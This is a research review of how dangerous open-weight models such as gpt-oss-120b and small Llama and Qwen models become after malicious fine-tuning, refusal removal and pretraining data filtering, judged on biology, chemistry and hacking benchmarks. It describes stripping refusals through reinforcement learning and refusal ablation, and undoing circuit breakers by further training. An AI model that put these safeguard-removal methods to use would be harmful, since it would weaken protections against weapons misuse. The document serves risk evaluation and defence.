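The study assumes an attacker who understands machine learning, has good infrastructure for training models, can collect specialist data and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker can't build a model like gpt-oss-120b from scratch but can train an existing one much further. OpenAI's researchers simulated the attacker using the company's best methods, which are probably better than those of most real attackers. They also note that a novice would probably lack the expertise to assemble some of the biology data they used.

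Their main method was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. They first used it to stop the model from refusing, by rewarding answers that complied with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and the model did as well as before on general tests such as GPQA. In Dombrowski and colleagues' study, by contrast, malicious fine-tuning had damaged the general ability of the smaller Llama models.

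The researchers then trained separate versions of the model to try to raise its ability in biology and hacking. They trained the biology version to search the web while working on problems from public question sets, private data, and laboratory protocols into which o3, a closed OpenAI model, had inserted errors. They added the protocols because, in early experiments, the model was furthest behind human experts at finding such errors. The hacking version practised on 264 capture-the-flag challenges with a command line and a browser.

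OpenAI didn't try to improve the model's ability to speed up AI research, the third danger its framework tracks, because it judged the model far from the High level and unlikely to gain much from a little more training. OpenAI described its methods only in outline and did not release the fine-tuned models.

### Biology results

Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High, and with three large open-weight models: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. They used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker might get by tricking a closed model.

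Four biology tests provided most of the evidence. The long-form test asks about the stages of creating a biological threat, and another model grades the answers against a detailed rubric. The tacit knowledge test consists of multiple-choice questions meant to be obscure to anyone without experience in the field. ProtocolQA asks how to fix a published protocol that contains a serious error, and the version used here has 108 short-answer questions. For TroubleshootingBench, scientists wrote down 52 protocols they had used themselves. These protocols can't be found online, so a model is unlikely to have seen them in training.

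| Test | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b against experts | Against o3 | Against the open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | About 20% | Above | Below | No clear difference |
| Tacit knowledge | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (the experts' most common answers) | Above the first, below the second | One point above | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | 42% (median), 54% (stricter standard) | Below both | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
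| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below | Below | Clearly above |

On the tacit knowledge test, the model did better than most individual specialists but worse than the answers that specialists most often chose as a group, so whether it reached "expert level" depends on the baseline. On the two troubleshooting tests, it scored below the stated baselines even after the researchers trained it on protocols with errors. However, TroubleshootingBench has only 52 questions, so a score near the baseline has a margin of error of about 13 points either way.

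Much of the gain from malicious fine-tuning came from removing refusals and adding a browser. Training on biology data seems to have added less. Testing a small model with refusals removed and a search tool attached would therefore probably capture a large part of the worst case at a small fraction of the cost.

SecureBio ran four more tests: the three troubleshooting tests that Meta also used and World-class Biology, a set of 70 open-ended questions that test rare expertise. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about as well as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. SecureBio also gave the models agent tasks and probed them manually. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), SecureBio concluded that the fine-tuned model was still less reliable and had less depth than o3 overall.

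Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out too late for SecureBio's tests, so OpenAI ran its own comparison and found them competitive with the fine-tuned model. No open model was best on every biology test, and on most tests at least one other open model scored close to gpt-oss-120b.

### Hacking results

Malicious fine-tuning improved hacking ability much less. OpenAI sorted its capture-the-flag challenges into high school, collegiate and professional levels, and kept the professional ones out of the training data. It gave each model 16 attempts at each challenge and used them to estimate the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts. On the professional challenges, the fine-tuned model scored three points below o3 and slightly above the original model, a gain within the margin of error.

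The researchers also used five "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which the model must carry out an attack from start to finish. Four were easy by OpenAI's standards and one was medium. No model completed any of them unaided. The paper implies that some attempts succeeded when the models received hints, but the model card states that none did. OpenAI expects that a security professional could solve all five.

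Removing refusals couldn't help in OpenAI's hacking tests, because the original model never refused in them. Meta's evaluators later suspected that "soft refusals" had held gpt-oss-120b back on Cybench, but OpenAI's result suggests that these explain little of the model's weakness. Access to a browser didn't help either. The fine-tuned model made no attempt to use it 74% of the time, and found something useful by browsing only 4% of the time.

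Most failures came from the model's general weaknesses as an agent. It wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools, ignored hints or abandoned promising approaches too soon. The researchers tried other ways to raise the scores, such as training on a stronger model's successful solutions and having gpt-oss-120b choose among several possible next steps. None added more than four points.

This is weaker reassurance for later models than for gpt-oss-120b. If the obstacle in 2025 was a lack of general skill at long computer tasks, ordinary training for office work and programming can remove it, so a model can become better at hacking without being trained on any hacking material.

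An attacker can also make more attempts. To estimate how many the model would need, the researchers fitted this formula to its results:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, k is the number of attempts, and α describes how much a repeated attempt adds. Attempts are independent if α is 1, but if α is 0.5, a hundred attempts are equivalent to only ten independent ones. The fitted curve reaches 75% on the professional challenges after 367 attempts. That is a long extrapolation from 16 attempts, and it assumes that there is no challenge the model can never solve.

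Hundreds of attempts would be practical for someone searching public code for flaws on their own computer, but probably not for an attacker trying to stay hidden on a live system.

### Why OpenAI judged the model to be below High

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the senior staff who weigh such evidence, concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the High capability level in biology and chemistry or in cyber, even after malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI also concluded that releasing the model would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. In the version of their study published at a 2026 machine-learning conference, Wallace and colleagues describe the net new harm from the release as "limited".

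The hacking judgement looks secure, given the failures on the cyber ranges. The biology judgement was closer, because the fine-tuned model roughly matched o3 on SecureBio's tests and o3 itself was near the threshold. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the study's methods and points out that o3 had beaten the expert baselines on three of OpenAI's four biology tests. ProtocolQA was the exception, so its result seemed especially important to the classification.

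METR therefore asked for extra checks on ProtocolQA. An earlier version had overestimated the models' performance, so OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models. The new TroubleshootingBench gave some independent support, since o3 also fell short of the experts. The case for "below High" in biology thus rests largely on the models' weakness at diagnosing failed laboratory work.

The three outside reviewers were METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, who has co-written research on hacking by AI agents. OpenAI showed them a draft of the study, details of the training data and results from an earlier trial of the method on o4-mini, another closed model. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 they had marked urgent. In response, it added training data on protocol errors, updated an old virology test and reported refusals separately from other failures.

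OpenAI declined three urgent recommendations. One was to use more elaborate software around the model in every test, but OpenAI expected little further gain from this. Another was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because no other available test gave the same signal.

The third concerned attackers who might put most questions to a strong closed model and turn to an open one only for those the closed model refuses. A reviewer asked OpenAI to estimate how much gpt-oss-120b would add in that role. OpenAI answered that the exercise would show little because closed models rarely refuse the harmless questions in its tests. This is a fair point about the tests, but it leaves open how useful gpt-oss-120b would be for requests that closed models do refuse.

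METR's review was narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and it didn't ask METR whether to release the model. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over its published account. METR says the approval process did not change its conclusions, though it removed one reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request.

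METR's main remaining complaint was about the threshold for High capability. It had asked which expert baselines a model must exceed, and OpenAI replied that it had registered thresholds for biology and chemistry internally in advance, but did not share them. The model card gives an indicative threshold for TroubleshootingBench, the experts' 36.4%, but doesn't explain how that result combines with the others. Outsiders can therefore see that the fine-tuned model scored below o3 on most tests, but not how far either model was from High.

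### Objections to the study

OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b for harm but tested rival open models without fine-tuning and, in most comparisons, without a browser. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this underestimates what the rivals could do. Because the bias exaggerates any lead gpt-oss-120b has over them, it strengthens the claim that the release added little. But the study can't show how dangerous the rivals would be after the same treatment, and one of them might have surpassed o3.

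A more serious objection is that the benchmarks may miss real uplift, since nobody measured whether novices did better with the model than without it. The researchers respond by comparing models on the same tests. If o3 does not provide enough uplift to be rated High, a model that scores no better probably doesn't either. This assumes that the judgement about o3 is right and that two models with equal scores are equally useful to a beginner. The researchers acknowledge that their scores don't capture differences in how easily models can be modified or how often they give false answers.

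Tests with people could check this assumption. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, describes a study in which participants spent up to 13 hours on the longest of ten biology tasks, which included virology troubleshooting. Even that study took place entirely on computers, so it could not show whether participants would have succeeded in a laboratory.

The researchers may also not have reached the model's best performance. Their tools were simple, and their training data was limited and had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They didn't train the model on the hazardous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training text, though they think this might have made it more capable. OpenAI's unusually strong training methods partly offset these limits, and several other techniques failed to raise the hacking scores, which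 suggests that no easy gains were left.

METR raises a case that the study excludes. A biology start-up with more money than the study's hypothetical attacker might retrain the model extensively for legitimate research and publish the result, which others could then train further. Neither the start-up nor the people who misused its model would need all the skills that OpenAI assumed its single attacker had.

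### What the results mean for gpt-oss-20b

The researchers fine-tuned only gpt-oss-120b, though the study refers to it as "gpt-oss". They chose it because it was more capable than gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI published no hazard scores for the smaller model after malicious fine-tuning, and the biology and hacking evaluations in the gpt-oss model card also focus on the larger one.

The smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, matters because far more people can run it. OpenAI released both models with most of their weights compressed to about four bits each. In that form, gpt-oss-120b needs a graphics card with 80 gigabytes of memory, while gpt-oss-20b runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes. The general test results given here are OpenAI's, with both models set to reason at length.

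| Test | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 6.7% | 16.8% |
| HealthBench Hard (difficult health conversations) | 10.8% | 30.0% |
| GPQA Diamond, no tools | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions), no tools | 10.9% | 14.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 17.3% | 19.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 60.7% | 62.4% |

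The small model is much weaker at recalling facts. It also guesses instead of declining to answer, and it answered 91% of SimpleQA questions wrong, compared with 78% for the larger model. A novice who relied on it for obscure laboratory details would mostly get errors. Tools narrow the gap, as results on Humanity's Last Exam show, and the two models are nearly equal at programming.

If gpt-oss-120b stayed below the High threshold after malicious fine-tuning, gpt-oss-20b very probably would too. The smaller model has weaker knowledge of biology. In hacking, gpt-oss-120b could not finish even the easier cyber ranges, so gpt-oss-20b would be just as far from the threshold even if it matched the larger model.

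OpenAI used 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips to train gpt-oss-120b, and a little over a tenth as many to train gpt-oss-20b. At a hypothetical price of $2 an hour, that is about $4 million for the larger model and less than half a million for the smaller one. An attacker with the imagined budget of several million dollars could thus spend more on altering gpt-oss-20b than OpenAI spent on its training run, and could train it on a great deal of new text. But the larger model is free to download too, so an attacker with that much money would have little reason to start from the smaller one.

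This upper bound is inferred from indirect evidence. Outside researchers have tested gpt-oss-20b on known software flaws, but this covers only part of what an attack requires. Meta's comparison used gpt-oss-120b, so its figures for virology and laboratory protocols don't apply to gpt-oss-20b.

The bound also doesn't extend to other small models. Google's Gemma 4 31B beats gpt-oss-120b on GPQA Diamond, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B matches it with less than a tenth as many parameters. On SecureBio's human pathogen test, Meta's Muse Glimmer does at least as well as the released version of gpt-oss-120b. Even if these models have gained less in factual recall, their developers can't rely on OpenAI's test of a 2025 model that is weaker or roughly equal.

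### Malicious fine-tuning of later small models

Wallace and colleagues warned that if AI kept improving at a similar pace, even small open models might reach the High capability level. They also wanted developers to consider a model's absolute risk as well as the risk it adds beyond existing models, so that a series of small increases doesn't go unnoticed.

The leading closed models have also improved. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI treats as High capability, scored about 54% on the Virology Capabilities Test. Meta measured about 41% for gpt-oss-120b as released, on the questions that need no images. The two scores are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that a small model that matches gpt-oss-120b still trails GPT-5.6 Sol in virology.

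Wallace and colleagues call for methods that would stop users from training a model for certain tasks, and for stronger societal defences against biological and cyber attacks, to keep open releases safe as models become more capable. Research on methods to restrict training is at an early stage. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2025) lists 16 unsolved problems and notes that there is little research on safety tools designed for open-weight models.

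Published tests of small models mostly use only parts of OpenAI's method. Dombrowski and colleagues removed refusals but didn't try to add knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained small models on hazardous biology text to see whether the models would learn material the researchers had kept out of their original training. Both studies date from the summer of 2025, and neither covers the small reasoning models released since.

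Google's and Meta's reports on Gemma and Code World Model don't include a comparable worst-case estimate. Producing one for a model such as Gemma 4 31B would require removing its refusals, training it in biology and hacking, and giving it a browser and a command line, all of which OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This should cost less than OpenAI's study did, because each training step on a smaller model takes less computing. The specialist data would cost just as much, and the evaluators would still need human baselines to judge the results.

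## A 6.9-billion-parameter model trained without hazardous biology text

In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested where a model's hazardous knowledge comes from. They trained several small models from scratch on the same material, but left out text related to biological threats for some of them. Comparing models from different developers can't settle this question, because outsiders can't see how their training texts differ. OpenAI's fine-tuning study also provides little evidence on this, because it estimated how much hazardous ability an attacker could add to a finished model.

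### Filtering the training text

The models all had the same design and 6.9 billion parameters, and each was trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from about 410 million English-language web documents. The last 50 billion came half from web pages and half from a richer mixture of scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and question-and-answer text. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on WMDP's biology questions, a score high enough for them to measure a drop in the filtered models.

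The main filter used a list of 6,178 technical terms that a language model extracted from about 15,000 scientific papers, which WMDP's developers had classed as close to hazardous knowledge. The filter flagged documents that contained at least two of the terms, or 8.4% of the web documents in the first stage.

The researchers tested a strong and a weak filter. The strong filter deleted every flagged document. The weak filter did the same for the first 500 billion tokens, but for the last 50 billion it kept flagged documents that a small classifier classified as safe. This cut the deletions at that stage from 9.4% of documents to 5.0%. All the models were trained on the same number of tokens, and the filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

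The filters were crude. On a set of labelled documents, the term list caught 98% of the hazardous ones, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. The deleted texts included a news report on oil prices during the COVID-19 pandemic and an encyclopedia article about a basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) identifies accurate labelling of very large collections as the critical challenge for this method.

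### Hazardous and general knowledge

The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, on the subset designed to resist shortcuts, and in the cloze format, which hides the answer options. Random guessing would score 25% on all three. MMLU is a general test of school and university subjects, and the last row averages the MMLU score with scores on three tests of reading and common sense.

| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
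|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, all questions | 53% | 40% | 41% |
| WMDP biology, robust subset | 43% | 35% | 34% |
| WMDP biology, cloze | 36% | 24% | 27% |
| MMLU | 45% | 43% | 45% |
| Average of four general tests | 56% | 56% | 58% |

Filtering caused little loss of general knowledge. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by less than two points. The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from a seven-point gain on one reading test, and that gain is probably due to chance variation between training runs.

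The measured effect of filtering on hazardous knowledge depends on the test format. In the cloze test, the filtered models did about as well as blind guessing. On the full set of multiple-choice questions, they showed a little over half as much knowledge as the unfiltered model. After the usual correction for guessing, the unfiltered model scored 37% and the strongly filtered one scored 20%.

Some of the filtered models' remaining performance probably came from skill at taking tests. They scored between 49% and 57% on the questions that other models had answered correctly from the answer choices alone. Multiple-choice practice added two points to the scores of both the unfiltered model and a filtered one, so lack of practice with the format doesn't explain the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models.

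The researchers also tried teaching filtered models false biology, using documents that a language model had rewritten to contain errors. This often raised the models' WMDP scores. The researchers suspect that biology-themed text made the models better at exploiting cues in the questions.

### Where a small model's knowledge comes from

By the corrected score, the unfiltered model learned over a third of WMDP's biology answers, although nobody had set out to teach it about weapons. It was slightly atypical because the researchers used more scientific text than usual in the last stage of training to raise its WMDP score. But academic text made up less than 3% of its training text, and ordinary models of a similar size, such as OLMo 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, score higher. O'Brien and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to their models' much shorter training.

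Hazard-related text seems to be a small but regular part of the web. When the researchers set the classifier to delete only documents it rated more likely than not to be hazardous, it removed 0.94% of the web documents, or nearly four million. A developer that trains on a broad sample of the web will therefore include a good deal of this text unless it removes it.

The strong filter lowered the WMDP biology score by 13 points without changing the number of parameters, compared with a 16-point drop from Llama 3.1 8B to Llama 3.2 1B in tests by Dombrowski and colleagues. Parameter count limits how many facts a model can hold, and the training text determines which facts those are. Two models with 7 billion parameters can therefore pose quite different risks, depending on whether their developers removed hazardous text from the training data.

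This reasoning applies less to behaviour than to facts. O'Brien and colleagues also tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another team, one of which was trained on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful content. That model resisted harmful further training only slightly better than the unfiltered one, and it was easier to manipulate with a prompt full of examples. The researchers' explanation is that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, whereas willingness to comply with harmful requests doesn't depend on any particular knowledge.

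### OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss and o4-mini

OpenAI reported a different result the same month. Wallace and colleagues explain that OpenAI filtered hazardous biology text out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology-related datasets. OpenAI had not halved those datasets for its closed model o4-mini, which scored about the same as gpt-oss on general science and mathematics tests, so it expected o4-mini to do better in biology. For a fair comparison, the researchers gave o4-mini the same training to reduce refusals. The two models still scored about the same on biology, and OpenAI concluded that reducing the data had brought no "easy wins".

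In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a collection of posts on the forum LessWrong, O'Brien (2026) finds this hard to reconcile with his team's results. The difference has several possible explanations, and more than one could be true.

The most likely explanation is how strict the filtering was. Suppose a fact appears in ten documents. If a developer deletes half of the biology documents at random, five of the ten remain on average, and the chance that all ten disappear is about one in a thousand. A filter that catches each hazardous document 98% of the time would remove all ten in about 82% of cases. Deleting half of the data at random should therefore mostly affect facts that appear only once or twice.

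The comparisons also differ in how well they isolate the effect of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues changed the training text and kept the model's design and the amount of training fixed. OpenAI compared two separately developed models and relied on their similar general scores to show that they were otherwise alike. If o4-mini was worse at storing facts in general, its fuller biology data might only have made up for that weakness.

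Differences in what the tests measured may also matter. The 6.9-billion-parameter models had to recall facts and answer immediately, while both of OpenAI's models reason at length before answering, which can make up for some missing facts in biology.

Model size is a weaker explanation. A larger model might need fewer copies to learn a fact, and so lose less when the data is halved, but Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that thorough filtering has a greater effect on larger models. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, removing medical text from the training data as a harmless substitute for weapons knowledge. They measured how much computing an unfiltered model would have needed to predict medical text as badly as the filtered models did.

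For the largest model, deleting whole medical documents was equivalent to cutting the training computation by a factor of about 30, and deleting only the medical passages within documents was equivalent to cutting it by a factor of more than 7,000. Deleting only the passages also did less damage to neighbouring subjects such as biology. The trend may not continue to models with tens of billions of parameters, but it gives no reason to expect that filtering works only on very small models.

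*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a third experiment, in which Anthropic used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons before training models from scratch. Accuracy relative to chance on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33%, and the models kept their useful abilities. By the same measure, O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter reduced accuracy on all of WMDP's biology questions by 46%.

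These results are good evidence that removing nearly all the relevant text lowers a model's recall of it, and that halving the amount does little. A developer's statement that it filtered its training data is therefore uninformative unless the developer also says how much text it removed. O'Brien and colleagues note that several developers, including Google in its report on Gemma 3, mention filtering without explaining precisely what they removed, how much of it, or how they checked the result. Filtering could partly explain Google's finding that Gemma 3's hazardous knowledge was "low", but its report doesn't provide enough detail to tell.

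### Training the filtered models on hazardous text

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to restore the missing knowledge with further training. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with 24,453 papers that WMDP's developers had collected as examples of knowledge to remove from models. The collection suited the test well because it includes papers that the question writers had used. The researchers trained the models for up to 10,000 steps (parameter updates) on a total of 305 million tokens. Scores rose but stayed well below the unfiltered model's.

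The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, which further trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of a chosen subject. As released, models with circuit breaking were slightly better than filtered ones at suppressing hazardous knowledge in multiple-choice tests, but they quickly lost this protection under further training, even on harmless encyclopedia text. Filtered models gained no hazardous knowledge from the harmless text. O'Brien and colleagues report that filtered models outperformed earlier methods by more than a factor of ten.

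They also acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. The training took about 17 hours on two graphics cards, and someone able to run a hundred steps can easily run thousands. They argue that an attacker would run short of good text before computing power, because choosing the right documents takes expertise. That is plausible for unpublished know-how, but less so for facts in open scientific papers.

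Filtering has little practical value for a model this weak. At a hypothetical $2 an hour for each graphics card, a full training run would cost about $31,000, so the wealthy attacker in OpenAI's study could train an unfiltered copy. Most people would instead download Llama 3.1 8B, which has more knowledge. Filtering would protect the public only if a developer applied it to a model that was better than the available alternatives.

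Studies from 2026 differ on how durable the protection from filtering is. Rathi and Radford found token-level filtering ten times as robust as a leading method for removing knowledge from trained models. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also trained a model to be bad at medical text while it learned everything else from filtered data. At one billion parameters, their model needed more than 20 times as much medical text as a model with filtering alone to match an unfiltered model at predicting such text. Both studies used medicine as a substitute for weapons knowledge, and neither tested a model larger than 1.8 billion parameters.

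Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) examined O'Brien and colleagues' models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They dispute that the missing text explains the models' resistance, because the filtered model's slower recovery could vanish without any additional data. Their experiments were short, at 293 steps against 10,000, but they make the claim that filtering provides lasting protection much less secure. The objection concerns only how fast a model can relearn. The filtered models still knew less at release, so the evidence about where hazardous knowledge comes from is unaffected.

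### Information supplied in the prompt

Filtering also leaves a model able to use hazardous information in its prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on summaries of biology papers. Each question was meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for one who could read the summary. With the summary in the prompt, the filtered models performed well, as did the unfiltered model. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both trained the model further and supplied the summary.

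In 2025 the team played down this weakness because people can search for papers themselves. O'Brien changed his mind in autumn 2026. He now thinks he was judging by the chatbots of 2025, and he offers his own work as a counterexample, since he can program yet still gains a great deal from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock. He worries that his paper gave "a too rosy picture" of filtering and that companies will mistake filtering for a complete solution. He thinks developers of open-weight models need methods that stop a model both from learning the hazardous material and from reasoning about it when someone supplies it.

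A commenter on his posts argued that a model lacking certain facts might still work them out from general chemistry and biology if it reasons well enough, and that a developer could prevent this only by weakening the model across the board. The 6.9-billion-parameter models couldn't be used to test this because the researchers never trained them to hold a conversation, use tools or reason at length. Small models released since then, such as Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, have improved most at this kind of reasoning.

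## Chemical weapons knowledge in small open models

The filtering experiments removed text about biology, and most tests of finished models concern biology too. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic all group chemical weapons with biological ones in their thresholds, but very few tests support their judgements about chemical weapons.

### One category, mostly biological tests

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* lists eleven tests for chemical and biological risk. Ten concern biology, though one of these also covers toxins, and the only chemistry test is the 408-question chemistry part of WMDP. Yet Meta's first threat scenario covers both chemical and biological weapons.

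In OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, the four main tests used by Wallace and colleagues and the four added by SecureBio were likewise all biological. The researchers also trained a model on WMDP's chemistry questions, so its score on those questions would have meant little.

Google tested Gemma on a separate set of questions about chemical hazards, each with a fixed right answer. MacKnight, Aung and Gomes developed the set, which Google cites as a 2024 personal communication, so outsiders can't run it on other models. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* gives a single rating, "low", for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge, so readers can't tell how the chemistry result compared with the others.

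Reflection gave Beam four tests of biological knowledge, two agent tasks in DNA design, a test of biological refusals and a trial with human participants. For chemistry, the *Beam Model Technical Report* describes one capability test, again WMDP. Reflection concluded, partly from an outside assessment, that Beam's chemical knowledge is limited to general, publicly available science. WMDP can't support that conclusion by itself because its writers left out sensitive material, so it doesn't test for dangerous non-public knowledge.

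*Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) describes a second chemistry test, given to a closed model, that goes slightly beyond recall. Experts built it from images of chemical structures, and the model had to recognise the compound, assess its hazards, decide whether to answer and then answer correctly. The test mixes knowledge with willingness to help, which an evaluator of an open-weight model needs to separate.

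OpenAI puts biology first because of its potential severity. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a paper on a family of open models, instead considers an attacker working at home. Its weapons test includes chemical weapons but leaves out biological and nuclear weapons, because such an attacker would lack the equipment or components. Both choices are reasonable, but the home attacker is closer to the person likely to use a small model on a laptop, and most published tests put biology first.

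Testing only biology is a problem partly because biology scores don't seem to predict chemistry scores, at least among strong models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) gave 18 open and closed models the same tests. Nine of its results on WMDP biology fall between 83% and 86%, but the chemistry scores for those nine range from 65% to 79%, a spread far too wide to be chance. Similarly, in Meta's figures, Qwen3-Coder was 3 points behind Llama 4 Maverick in biology and 11 points behind in chemistry.

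### WMDP chemistry scores by size

Dombrowski and colleagues published chemistry scores for the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families alongside the biology and cyber scores. They scored models by answer likelihood, whereas the 18-model study let models write their answers. The table gives both sets of scores, in percent, for the models as released.

| Model | Answer likelihood | Written answer |
|---|---|---|
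| Llama 3.2 1B | 40 | – |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53 | 53.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65 | 64.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 73 | 69.4 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 37 | – |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 44 | – |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 61 | 59.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 64 | 64.5 |

The two methods agree to within four points, which is good evidence that the scores are roughly right.

Model size affects scores more in chemistry than in biology. Llama's chemistry score rose 13 points from 1 to 8 billion parameters, 12 points from 8 to 70 billion, and 8 points from 70 to 405 billion. The last step added only 3 points in biology. After correction for guessing, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 37% in chemistry and the largest scored 64%. The smaller model's score was a little under three-fifths of the larger one's, compared with about four-fifths in biology. Part of this difference arises because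 biology scores are near their ceiling, while the chemistry questions still leave strong models room to improve.

Meta's scores for its own model and three larger ones fit this pattern:

| Model | Total parameters | WMDP chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Code World Model | 32 billion | 64.6% ± 4.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 480 billion | 65.9% ± 4.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | about 120 billion | 73.3% ± 4.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 400 billion | 76.5% ± 4.2 |

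With only 408 questions, two models' scores must differ by six or seven points before the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Code World Model is clearly behind Llama 4 Maverick and probably behind gpt-oss-120b, but its score is too close to distinguish it from the far larger Qwen3-Coder, or from Qwen2.5 32B and Qwen2.5 72B. These results are precise enough to separate an 8-billion-parameter model from a 70-billion-parameter one, but not to rank models of about the same size.

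Mistral Small 3.1, an open model with 24 billion parameters released in the same month as Gemma 3 27B, scored 65.0% in the 18-model study. If Gemma's chemistry knowledge is typical for its size, Google applied the label "low" to a model that would know about half of WMDP's chemistry answers.

Removing safeguards changed the models' chemistry accuracy by at most five points, whichever method Dombrowski and colleagues used. Compliance with dangerous requests rose as much as it had in biology. After refusal ablation, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 99% of 312 dangerous chemistry requests, up from 2%, and Qwen2.5 32B complied with 100%, up from 18%. For anyone prepared to remove its safeguards, a small model is therefore limited by what it knows.

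### An expert baseline that a 1.5-billion-parameter model reaches

The 18-model study reports that every model it tested beat the expert baseline of 43.3% in chemistry. It concludes that knowledge useful for chemical weapons could be readily accessible across current models.

The expert baseline is too weak to show that small models match specialists' knowledge of chemical weapons. It comes from two experts who answered without any reference material, and their score, corrected for guessing, implies that they knew about a quarter of the answers. Qwen2.5 1.5B, which runs on a phone, scored 44% in Dombrowski and colleagues' tests, but few people would conclude that it understands chemical weapons as well as a specialist does. The questions cover many topics, only a few of which any one chemist knows deeply, so the test favours models with broad but shallow knowledge. SecureBio's baselines for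 molecular biology and human pathogens are more meaningful because they match the questions to each expert's specialty.

### Reasoning helps more in chemistry than in biology

Newer small models have improved in chemistry because of reasoning. The 18-model study tested two Qwen3 models with thinking mode off and on, as well as QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with the same foundation as Qwen2.5 32B. The table gives WMDP scores in percent.

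| Model | Chemistry, no reasoning | Chemistry, reasoning | Biology, no reasoning | Biology, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 54.7 | 61.8 | 77.0 | 78.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.3 | 67.2 | 82.9 | 83.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B / QwQ-32B | 59.8 | 69.6 | 80.7 | 82.2 |

Reasoning added 7 to 10 points in chemistry and less than 2 in biology, probably because a model can work out some chemistry answers from general principles, whereas the biology questions mostly test recall. A 7-point chemistry gain in one model could be partly luck, but luck is unlikely to explain three gains of that size. With thinking off, the Qwen3 models scored about the same as Qwen2.5 models of similar size.

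This makes flat biology scores less reassuring. In the same study, QwQ-32B matched Llama 3.1 405B (69.4%) and the closed GPT-4o (69.9%). The closed Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best score, 79.4%.

Reflection used answer-likelihood scoring, so Beam's 62.4%, which Reflection describes as limited, probably understates what Beam can do when it reasons. The models in Reflection's comparison scored between 58.6% and 78.2% under this method. A small model that scored 67% with reasoning is not necessarily better at chemistry than Beam.

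### Tests of toxicity and chemical safety

Few other chemistry tests include small open models. The 18-model study used two more knowledge tests. One is the toxicity and safety part of ChemBench, a general chemistry benchmark, with 675 multiple-choice questions. In the other, from the SciKnowEval benchmark, models judge the toxicity of 870 molecules.

ChemBench scores rose with size within each family, from 33.0% for Llama 3.1 8B to 40.1% for the 405-billion-parameter version, and from 30.0% for Qwen2.5 7B to 37.9% for the 72-billion-parameter version. Qwen3 32B, a borderline small model, scored 44.9% with reasoning, the same as DeepSeek-R1, an open model about 20 times its size. This was close to the scores of the best closed models of mid-2025, though no model scored above 47.7%.

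The toxicity predictions are less useful for judging the effect of model size, because the test ranked models in an unlikely order. Scores ranged from 39.8% to 62.9%, and Qwen3 8B (57.4%) beat OpenAI's closed o4-mini (54.5%), which did better than Qwen3 8B on every other chemistry knowledge test in the study.

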